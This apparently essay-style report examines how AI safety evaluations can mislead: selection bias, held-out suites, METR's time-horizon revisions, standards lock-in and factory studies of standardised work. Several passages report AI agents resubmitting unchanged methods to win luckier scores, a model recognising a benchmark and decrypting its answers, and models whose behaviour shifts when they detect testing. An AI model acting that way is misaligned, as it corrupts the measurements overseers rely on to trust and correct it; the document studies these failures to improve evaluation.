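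Refusing harmful requests is also weak evidence that a model will use tools safely. An agent may read a web page that contains hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, even when the user's request is harmless. Refusal is also not always the right response. A model that declines every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail people who need help.

The procedure also depends on the training grader being right. Anthropic warns that a language model may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even if the reply contains harmful information. In reinforcement learning, this mistake rewards the model being trained for attaching warnings to harmful replies, so it will probably do so more often. If the same grader marks the regression suite, the company will see scores improve even though the replies are still harmful.

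A regression suite is useful only while it represents how people use the model. Anthropic's guide for agent builders suggests turning the failures that users report into new tests. This helps, but only after something has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no tests because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify building one.

A suite can also leave out the opposite of the behaviour it tests, for example by checking that a model refuses harmful requests but not that it answers harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its safeguards), they rejected methods that made it refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only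 6% of harmless requests, well below the required minimum of 58%. A suite with only harmful requests would have given higher scores to the rejected methods.

Even a suite with the right checks may be too coarse to detect real losses. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities. They measured these with the same 700 questions each time, so few that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points on a test to count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell for the chosen method in all ten of their main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. Any one of these drops could be noise, but ten in the same direction suggest a real decline. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, its model could lose eight points every time and never fail this check, so the company should also compare new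 versions with a fixed older one.

### Choosing the best of twenty variants

Developers usually try several mixes of data and settings and keep the version that scores best. If they choose that version by its score on the regression suite, chance inflates the score, as it does for the best of ten prompts.

Suppose a company trains 20 variants that are equally safe, and each variant's score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will appear about 1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points better than it is. With 150 variants, the overestimate is about 5.3 points.

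Choosing the highest-scoring variant still makes sense if the variants really differ. If their true levels have a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer of 20 will be about 6.7 points above the average variant, and about 4.7 of those points will reflect a real difference. The company should keep this variant but report its score on new questions.

A high score can also come from training on test content or from learning the grader's errors. It may even reflect a real improvement that is limited to one style of question. A developer can tell these causes apart by changing one part of the test at a time:

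| Cause of the high score | New questions, same style and grader | Same replies, marked by careful people | Another test of the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in choosing a variant | Gain disappears | Gain mostly remains | Gain disappears |
| Training on test content | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Learning the grader's errors | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Depends on the grader |
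| A narrow improvement | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |

Luck and training on test content produce the same pattern in the table, but luck mainly inflates the winner's score, while leaked answers can raise the score of every variant trained on them. Answers can also leak during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, have spread through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories that a model can find while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. New questions would expose this too, but the cause is the test environment rather than the training.

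### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Selection becomes a bigger problem when software can try hundreds of training methods in a few days. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, reported trying to automate this search. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score.

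The score combined three to five public benchmarks by geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The agents had the benchmarks' names but not the test questions.

The team held out one further benchmark for each failure. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. Each held-out benchmark had to test the same underlying problem with different material. For prompt injection, for example, it put the model in the role of an agent with tools. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

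Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for further testing. Because the chosen method could have scored well partly by luck, they tested it again with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. Petri is a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

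This is strong evidence that the improvements didn't come just from luck or memorised answers. But the held-out benchmarks closely resembled the known ones. The team deliberately excluded other causes of the same failure, so a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure did not have to work on a model instructed to lie. For power-seeking, the held-out games were unseen but came from a benchmark the agents were already using.

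Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the automated result upwards, and they do not treat the comparison as direct.

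Anthropic's summary of the study makes Claude's lead over the researchers look larger than it was. It compares the 85% of the deception gap that Claude closed with the 20% that the researchers closed. The 85% is an average of Claude's best results over several runs, while the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Some agents deliberately exploited selection. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. One such attempt reached the top three for its failure, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

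In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over 60 hours closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Petri scored the attempts throughout the search, so the 65% probably includes some luck. The method used about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison is generous, because the experiment measured only ten failures and did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

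Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using fixed tests to decide whether a method works, so their conclusions depend on the quality of those tests.

### Scores on known and unseen tests

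Chen and colleagues also had a team of agents work on prompt injection using one benchmark, instead of several, to guide the training. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On one benchmark the agents had not used, it closed 2.0% of the gap, and on another it widened the gap by 11.9%. Since the agents never saw any test questions, memorised answers cannot explain the difference.

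Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each using a different benchmark, and the teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. On its team's benchmark, a typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. When they tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer with only one benchmark would have seen a large improvement, almost none of which carried over to the others.

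Using several benchmarks helped, but gains on them still predicted behaviour in conversation imperfectly. For two failures, the team took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking and ran 100 three-turn Petri conversations with each. Petri's grader scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
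| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method around the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In these conversations, most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, so a developer who kept choosing the top-scoring method would have gained little beyond that. The top method for deception was no safer than the middle one, and the bottom method was worse than no training, even though it had improved the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether progress levels off. The small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

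### Keeping a fixed suite beside a hidden one

Engineers still need fixed suites despite these results. They need tests they can inspect to find out why a model failed, and the same tests every time to know whether an old fault has returned. Hidden tests are poorly suited to both jobs, because anyone who studies the failures and changes the training in response starts to fit the model to the tests.

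A hidden suite is better for checking whether an improvement extends beyond the tests that guided it. Suppose a model's previous version scored 85% on the fixed suite and 78% on the hidden one, and the new version scores 97% and 79%. The rise of 12 points on the fixed suite and only 1 point on the hidden one suggests that most of the improvement is specific to the fixed suite. The gap between the two suites is weak evidence by itself, since the hidden questions may be harder. The company would also learn much less from the hidden score alone.

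The hidden suite stays useful only if the company rarely uses it to make choices. If the company tests all 20 variants on the hidden suite and keeps the best, the 3.7-point bias returns. It could instead choose a variant with the fixed suite, test only that variant on the hidden suite, and retire any hidden questions it later uses for training. It can also add the retired questions to the regression suite, which keeps that suite closer to current use.

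Another company's tests can serve a similar purpose. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Neither company was likely to have used the other's private tests to choose among its training variants, though the two might still have shared assumptions about what to test.

A model may still recognise hidden questions as a test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded from internal evidence that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If training has taught a model to behave well only when it recognises a test, its scores on both suites could improve while its behaviour in ordinary use stays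 the same.

A developer can look for this problem by training a similar model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the tests catch it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes such checks as one possible source of evidence that a test is reliable, but argues that existing exercises don't strongly support developers' claims. The developer could also put the deliberately faulty model through its usual safety training and then run both suites again. If the model now passes both but still shows its original fault in realistic use, the training has made the fault harder to detect without removing it.

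## Why an adopted procedure is hard to replace

Lock-in occurs when evaluators keep using a procedure because of what they would lose by switching, even when they know of a better one. After switching, they may be unable to compare new results with their own past results or with other people's current ones. A company that uses a fixed test suite to check whether an old fault has returned, for example, has a good reason not to change the suite. Evaluators who switch may also lose the protection of a rule that refers to the old procedure.

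### What a revision does to a published series

METR began publishing time horizons in March 2025, using a suite of 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced this version, TH1, with a 228-task version called TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, generally because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the margins of error for strong models. The estimates moved as follows:

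| Model | Horizon under TH1 (minutes) | Horizon under TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 under TH1, and about 61 times under TH1.1. Comparing the new figure for GPT-5 with the old one for GPT-4 gives 40, which matches the ratio under neither version. METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same models. METR attributes most of these differences to the tasks and random noise. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

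To keep the series comparable, METR had to rerun old models, but it reran only 14 of 33. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the agent software, so METR joined its old estimates for these three to the new ones for later models. The combined series has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-3.5's horizon might have fallen under the new tasks as GPT-4's did, which would make the trend steeper.

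A second revision, in March 2026, was much easier. METR models the chance that an AI model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). When h is 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours if β is 1, but only 30 minutes if β is 0.5. METR (2026) explains that its software had mistakenly penalised high values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Because a strong model solves most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the model's horizon. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

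METR could make this correction for every model, including those it can no longer run, because it had kept the results of each attempt. Changing the tasks, however, requires running the old models again. An evaluator who saves only final scores would also have to rerun them to revise the analysis.

In March, METR tried several other curves and checked how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. A version with the same β for every model predicted best. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to about 7. In mid-2026, METR's log of changes, last updated in May, included no switch to any of these. This looks a little like lock-in, but METR had spent limited time on each alternative, and most of the results stayed within its wide margins of error. If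 it changed the formula whenever a slightly better one turned up, readers would struggle to tell whether a change in the horizons came from better models or from the new formula.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page keeps TH1 and TH1.1 side by side, dates each change and links to the code and raw data. Readers can compare two models under the same version or recompute the figures under their own assumptions.

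### When nobody wants to switch first

Replacing a popular measure also requires its users to switch. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report and says that forecasters build on it. A rival measure would start without these users or a history.

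The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose two evaluators, A and B, share an old procedure, and a better one appears. Each gets a benefit of 4 if both keep the old procedure and 5 if both switch. If only one switches, each gets 2, because they can no longer compare results. If A chooses first and knows that B's benefits are the same as its own, A will switch, because B will then get 5 by following and only 2 by staying. Farrell and Saloner concluded that nobody gets stuck with an inferior standard when everyone has full information and identical preferences.

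Switching becomes difficult when A is unsure what B wants. B might value a long series of old results too much to abandon it. If A thinks there is a chance q that B will follow, switching is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) on average, compared with 4 if both stay. A should go first only if q is above two-thirds. B may reason the same way, so both can wait even though both would gain from a switch. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. They found that communication solves the problem if both sides want the same thing, but can make it worse if they don't. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives government institutes a place to discuss switching.

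AI evaluators can also make switching less risky by running both the old and the new procedure on the same model. Suppose this lowers A's payoff by 0.5 for as long as B keeps the old procedure. If B never switches, A gets 3.5 instead of 2. A one-in-three chance that B will follow is then enough to justify A going first.

METR replaced Vivaria, the evaluation software it had built in 2023, with UK AISI's Inspect. METR reports that it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models' horizons barely differed, with o3's at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. This showed METR that the software accounted for only a small share of the changes in its series. The switch succeeded, but it was to a tool that others already used. Leaving Inspect would be harder, because METR, Apollo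 Research and AISI would all have to adopt a better harness at about the same time.

Early choices can also persist for reasons unrelated to quality. In a 1989 model by the economist Brian Arthur, people with different preferences choose in turn between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If the first people to choose happen to favour one technology, its lead can grow until it attracts even people who would otherwise have chosen the other. The best-known example, described by the economic historian Paul David in 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard, which survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought it.

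Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that QWERTY's inferiority was largely a myth. The main evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was a US Navy study that August Dvorak himself was probably involved in, and a later government study found no advantage in retraining typists. In later work they argued that a persistent standard is a real failure only if people could have known of a better one and the gain would have exceeded the cost of switching. They think proven cases are rare.

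AI testing has few clear cases by that standard. METR replaced its task suite after ten months. AISI keeps a token cap that it knows understates what new models can do, but it also publishes results at larger budgets. METR's chart has persistent critics. One of them, Witkin, argues in *Against the METR graph* that its tasks are too contrived to support the conclusions people draw from them. Yet Witkin also quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which calls the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. If the group is right, people use the chart because they lack a better one, which isn't lock-in.

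### Rules that refer to a procedure

The law can make switching harder even for a company with no old results to protect. The EU's AI Act states its obligations in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that such a standard takes legal effect when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The provider still has to comply with the law, but it no longer has to defend its own method in detail.

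Suppose a cited standard prescribes a robustness test, and researchers later find a better one. A company that keeps the old test still has the presumption, while one that uses only the new test must persuade an assessor that the test is adequate. The company that switches alone is again worse off, this time because of the law, and it can't fix the problem by talking to its competitors.

Removing the penalty would mean revising the standard. A committee drafts the text, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check an annex that links the standard's clauses to the law. National standards bodies then comment and vote, and the new version gains legal effect only once the EU cites it. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the first AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. By comparison, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after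 about five months. If a standard had named that test, the test would probably have lost credibility before the standard took effect.

Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why AI is hard to standardise. Standards assume stable methods that give consistent results across independent laboratories, but the same model can give different outputs on identical inputs. Providers often don't control all of their data. A small change in a test's data can cause a large drop in performance, and a test done at launch soon goes out of date because models are updated often. Bisconti and Galisai still consider standards necessary, because otherwise every provider would invent its own proof of compliance and every assessor would have to judge it from scratch.

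One proposal would keep performance thresholds out of general AI standards. A general standard would set out processes and families of tests, and a separate profile for each sector would add figures, such as the minimum share of ill patients that a diagnostic tool must detect. Reproducibility would mean that results stay within a stated range, not that outputs are identical. Hospitals and regulators could revise a medical threshold without reopening the general standard. A wrong assumption in a family of tests would be more serious than a wrong threshold, because every sector would share it.

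The AI Act lets providers of the most capable general-purpose models rely on the EU's Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The code requires valid and reproducible evaluations with state-of-the-art elicitation, but it does not prescribe a particular benchmark, so a developer can drop a bad test without waiting for an amendment. However, two developers can both comply and still produce results that cannot be compared.

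Company safety policies also tend to describe their thresholds in words, and a particular test becomes important when the company uses it to decide whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI did this when it rated o3-mini's autonomy largely on SWE-bench Verified. A newer case concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own benchmark index implied that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have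 crossed the threshold already.

METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If Anthropic replaced the index, it would have to run the new tests on its models from 2024 and 2025 as well, because it can't tell whether progress is "twice as fast" without an earlier pace for comparison. A measure is therefore harder to replace when the threshold is a rate of progress than when it is a level of ability, which requires testing only the newest model.

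A test can also gain authority without a legal rule. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations get their authority from their association with formal standards. In other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and tests then check whether products meet it. In AI, companies often create the evaluations first and describe them in the language of standards, without the voting rules and balanced representation that make standards legitimate. Decisions about whose safety matters then look technical. Software testers have had a similar dispute about who can speak for their profession.

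Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on public statements, such as OpenAI's claim to lead the way in safety and ARC Prize's description of benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". These statements are good evidence of how organisations promote evaluations, but weaker evidence that such language makes a bad test harder to drop. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on standards before choosing evaluations and to represent the public in both steps. That could make the choice of tests more legitimate, but it would probably also slow revision, because more people would have to agree to each change.

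### Tests that change and a format that stays

Abdu and Jacobs also describe a situation close to the opposite of lock-in, in which new benchmarks appear constantly and people agree so little about which to use that a company can pick those that suit it. Individual tests are indeed short-lived. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after eighteen months and its successor even sooner. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described TH1.1, released in late January, as nearly saturated, meaning that leading models could already do almost all of it. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

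Saturation forces evaluators to replace a test even if no committee organises the change, because a test that every leading model passes can't rank those models. But saturation removes tests for being too easy, not for measuring the wrong thing, and a harder replacement can keep the old assumptions. SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro all use software tests to decide whether a fix is correct. TH1 and TH1.1 both consist of tasks that a program can score. Will Orr and Edward Kang, whom Abdu and Jacobs quote, see benchmarking itself as the standard that resists change, whichever benchmark is popular.

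Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers. METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgements (quoted by Witkin). It has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own work, where the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

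Task length is one part of the format that has changed. METR's tasks now range from one second to over 20 hours, so the hardest are no longer short. But METR has measured how long people take on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and has estimated the rest.

Machine scoring has lasted longer, and the time it saves explains much of this. METR's evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 runs. At half an hour per run, a person would need 500 hours to score them, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work, whereas the whole evaluation now typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. Many evaluators would choose machine scoring even if they were starting afresh, so Liebowitz and Margolis could reasonably call it a sensible choice rather than lock-in. But existing software, published series and rules such as AISI's requirement for automatic scoring all make it harder to try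 anything else.

METR has begun the work of revising its evaluation procedure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some other abilities continued to improve exponentially.

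The new tasks differ from the old ones in subject and probably in difficulty, so the contrast isn't due only to how METR scored them. Machine-scored tests could still plausibly make models look more capable, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. The tasks that are easiest to score are therefore also the easiest to train on. A suite of such tasks could overstate a model's general progress even if every answer key were correct, and replacing it with another suite of the same kind would not reveal the error.

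## What studies of factories, firms and hospitals found about standardised work

Standardised work is a written sequence of steps that everyone who does a job must follow. Managers in other industries have argued for more than a century about who should write these procedures and who may change them. Researchers have studied standardised work in car plants, firms that file patents and operating theatres. Some of their findings apply to AI evaluation, but language models differ from cars and patients in ways that limit the comparison.

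### Taylor's one best way

The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor argued in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that every job has one best method, which a trained analyst can find by breaking the job into movements and timing them. His best-known example was loading pig iron at Bethlehem Steel, where he claimed that a well-chosen man who followed instructions could load about 47 tons a day instead of 12.5. Historians have since concluded that he embellished the story. Taylor wanted managers to impose the method, and Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, a study of a car plant in California, quotes his view that the duty of enforcing standards "rests with the management alone".

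The usual objection to standardised work is that the written method omits things that workers know. Software testers have made the same objection to standards for their own trade. Ted Holman, a team leader at the Californian plant, told Adler that whether a method works depends on small details, such as how high the parts are stacked or where the hoses run, which an engineer planning the job in an office never sees.

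Joel Smith, an official of the United Auto Workers union, said that workers in American car plants usually didn't follow the engineer's method. In his account, the engineer took the method to the foreman, who nodded and then substituted his own. The worker nodded at the foreman's version and did the job a third way, perhaps pretending to comply when the boss walked past. The company couldn't improve its official method because nobody was using it.

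AI evaluators can end up in the same position. Someone who reads the logs can see that a task names the wrong file, as one task did in the joint exercise on hacking, while whoever wrote it may have no reason to suspect an error. An evaluator who corrects the error without reporting it gets a better measurement, but the result no longer matches those of colleagues who ran the original task, and they don't find out why.

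### Toyota's version at the NUMMI plant

Adler studied New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture in which Toyota ran a former General Motors plant in Fremont, California. NUMMI timed work with a stopwatch, as Taylor had, but the workers did the timing themselves. Team members timed one another, picked out the best performance, broke it into small parts and looked for ways to improve each part. Their team leader compared the result with the best method on the other shift. The teams then wrote down a single version, and everyone followed it to the second until somebody proposed a better one. In Toyota's Japanese plants, the team leader usually did this analysis. A NUMMI manager said American workers had to do it themselves because they had a long history of conflict with engineers and supervisors.

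The teams had limited freedom. Both shifts had to use the same method, and each team had to negotiate with the teams before and after it on the line. Even a proposal to change the standard had to follow a detailed procedure.

NUMMI is unusually good evidence because it had largely the same workforce and factory as the GM plant before it. That plant closed in 1982 with more than 700 unresolved grievances, and on a typical day 20% to 25% of its workers were absent. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that 99% of NUMMI's production workers when it started making cars in December 1984 had worked at the old plant. The factory had changed little apart from a new metal-stamping plant. The figures below come from John Krafcik, a researcher who had worked at NUMMI as an engineer. Takaoka is the Japanese plant that Toyota used as the model.

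| Measure | GM-Fremont (1978) | NUMMI (1986) | Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours per car, corrected for differences in design and equipment | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability index | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

(Adler's draft prints 48.5 as the corrected total for GM-Fremont, but the two numbers that make it up are 24.2 and 4.9.)

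The correction reduces the saving from about half to a third. Absence also fell, to about 3%. More than 70% of the workers made suggestions each year, at an average of about six per employee, and participation later passed 85%. The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers, while NUMMI had none who set work methods. NUMMI could adjust to a new line speed in four to six weeks. One manager said a traditional plant would take six months to a year.

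It is hard to say how much of this came from letting workers write the standards. Toyota also supplied a car design already debugged in Japan, promised greater job security, and gave production workers over 250 hours of training in their first six months. Many of the workers had been unemployed for a long time, and some told Adler that fear of another closure kept them disciplined. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, replied that plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off without improving in this way, because their managers never changed how they managed.

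People also worked harder. Under GM-Fremont's standards, an experienced worker was busy for about 45 seconds in each minute, compared with about 57 under NUMMI's. In theory, that difference alone would cut the labour needed for a car by 21%, while the corrected hours of hourly-paid workers fell by 33%. More than half of the gain could therefore have come from less idle time. But the 45 and 57 seconds are planning norms, not measurements, and better methods may have made the busier pace bearable. Holman said he went home less tired than before.

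One assembly-line worker, Carlos Romero, called standardised work a joke. He didn't tell managers when he had seconds to spare because he expected them to fill the time with more work. Adler's account relies mainly on interviews with 16 managers, workers and union officials, and he calls his conclusions provisional.

### Enabling and coercive procedures

Romero and Holman followed the same kind of standard in the same plant, but one felt trapped by it and the other found it useful. Surveys of employees are similarly divided. Some link written rules to stress and alienation, while others link them to clearer roles and more satisfaction. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, argue that researchers had counted rules without asking what the rules were for. They distinguish enabling procedures, which help people master their work, from coercive procedures, which extract effort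 and obedience from people whom management doesn't trust.

They took four distinguishing features from the design of machines. Xerox had spent years trying to make its photocopiers foolproof, and users still walked away from paper jams. It then redesigned the machines so that users could see how the parts worked and clear a jam themselves. The same features apply to written procedures:

| Feature | Coercive example | Enabling example |
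|---|---|---|
| Repair: users can deal with a breakdown | Machine shops lock the control panel, and operators wait for a technician | NUMMI treats a departure from the method as a sign that a worker needs training or the method needs changing |
| Internal transparency: users know the reason for each step | A company gives workers instructions and leaves the reasons to its engineers | A product-development manual includes the best completed documents from past projects |
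| Global transparency: users see how their part fits the whole | People who make a suggestion never learn who judged it or why it failed | NUMMI explains its criteria and lets workers track a suggestion |
| Flexibility: users can adapt the sequence to the case | Engineers need a superior's approval to skip an unnecessary step | A company replaces one process for design changes with four, and explains how to choose |

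A government institute could apply all four to a shared hacking test. An evaluator who found a misnamed file would correct it, record the correction and send it to whoever maintains the test. The procedure would give the reason for each setting, including any cap on tokens. People who write the tasks would know which decision the score will be used for. The institute could also have a short procedure for minor updates to a model and a longer one for new models.

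One company in Adler and Borys's research had recently earned certification under ISO 9000, a family of international standards for managing quality. Its engineers wrote the procedures and had workers sign them like contracts. Managers said this would help them trace quality problems, but the workers thought it was meant to protect their superiors and secretly found ways around it. An AI laboratory that requires a signature on every test plan could likewise end up with orderly records while its staff secretly work around the procedures.

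Even a well-designed procedure can be misused. At another company, managers introduced a system to track the progress of design changes, then began using it to disparage rival departments. A senior manager had to insist that such procedures serve "as tools, not weapons". A public log of faults in AI tests could be misused in the same way. If competitors used each admission against the evaluator who made it, evaluators would stop admitting faults.

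Adler and Borys think enabling procedures require shared goals, which is the largest obstacle to applying this work to AI. Staff at a government institute who all want an accurate score resemble a NUMMI team. A developer testing its own model before a launch may prefer a particular result and, if allowed to repair the test, could keep changing it until the model passes. Some coercive features are reasonable in that situation, such as a ban on changing the scoring rule after seeing the results. The developer could still report a fault and propose a correction, as long as someone else decides whether the correction applies to the model under test.

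Adler later found the distinction too neat, arguing in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* (2012) that employees usually experience bureaucracy as enabling and coercive at once. That seems true of most AI testing standards, because the same text has to help honest evaluators and restrain self-serving ones.

### Volvo's Uddevalla plant

NUMMI's success doesn't show that good work requires detailed standards. Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden had no assembly line. Forty small teams each built complete cars, and each work cycle took 1.5 to 3.5 hours, compared with about a minute at NUMMI. In 1993 Adler and Robert Cole compared the two plants and preferred NUMMI, which needed 21 hours per car, compared with 40 at Uddevalla. They argued that individuals at Uddevalla learned a great deal, but that the plant had no mechanism for getting all its teams to adopt what one team discovered.

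The Swedish researcher Christian Berggren replied in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*. He wrote that NUMMI's workers would have looked much slower assembling Volvos, which were harder to put together and had less precisely made body parts. Uddevalla was also running at half its one-shift capacity because demand had collapsed, and it was still developing its production system, while NUMMI had taken over one that Toyota had refined for decades.

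Berggren argued mainly that comparing plants' performance at a single point in time can't show how fast they learn. From autumn 1990 to November 1992, Uddevalla cut its average assembly time per car by about an hour every month. Defects per car fell by 27% during 1992. When Volvo changed the car each year, Uddevalla returned to its normal pace in half the time the main plant in Gothenburg took, and spent 40% as much on training. Berggren thinks this was because workers who understood the whole car could see for themselves what a change affected.

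He also questioned how much ordinary workers contribute under the Japanese system. Managers at a Mitsubishi plant credited half of its productivity gains in the 1980s to easier-to-build designs, 30% to automation and only 20% to shop-floor improvements, most of which specialist teams made. If Toyota's plants were similar, the number of suggestions at NUMMI is a poor measure of their value.

Volvo closed Uddevalla in 1993, so nobody knows whether it would have caught up. Its rapid progress in 1992 also came after a change of managers. The new managers sent engineers to work in the assembly teams, spread the best methods across the plant and began a programme of continuous improvement, so Uddevalla was moving towards some shared methods. Berggren supports reliable standards for critical operations, but he thinks Toyota's control of every movement would destroy a team's ability to adapt.

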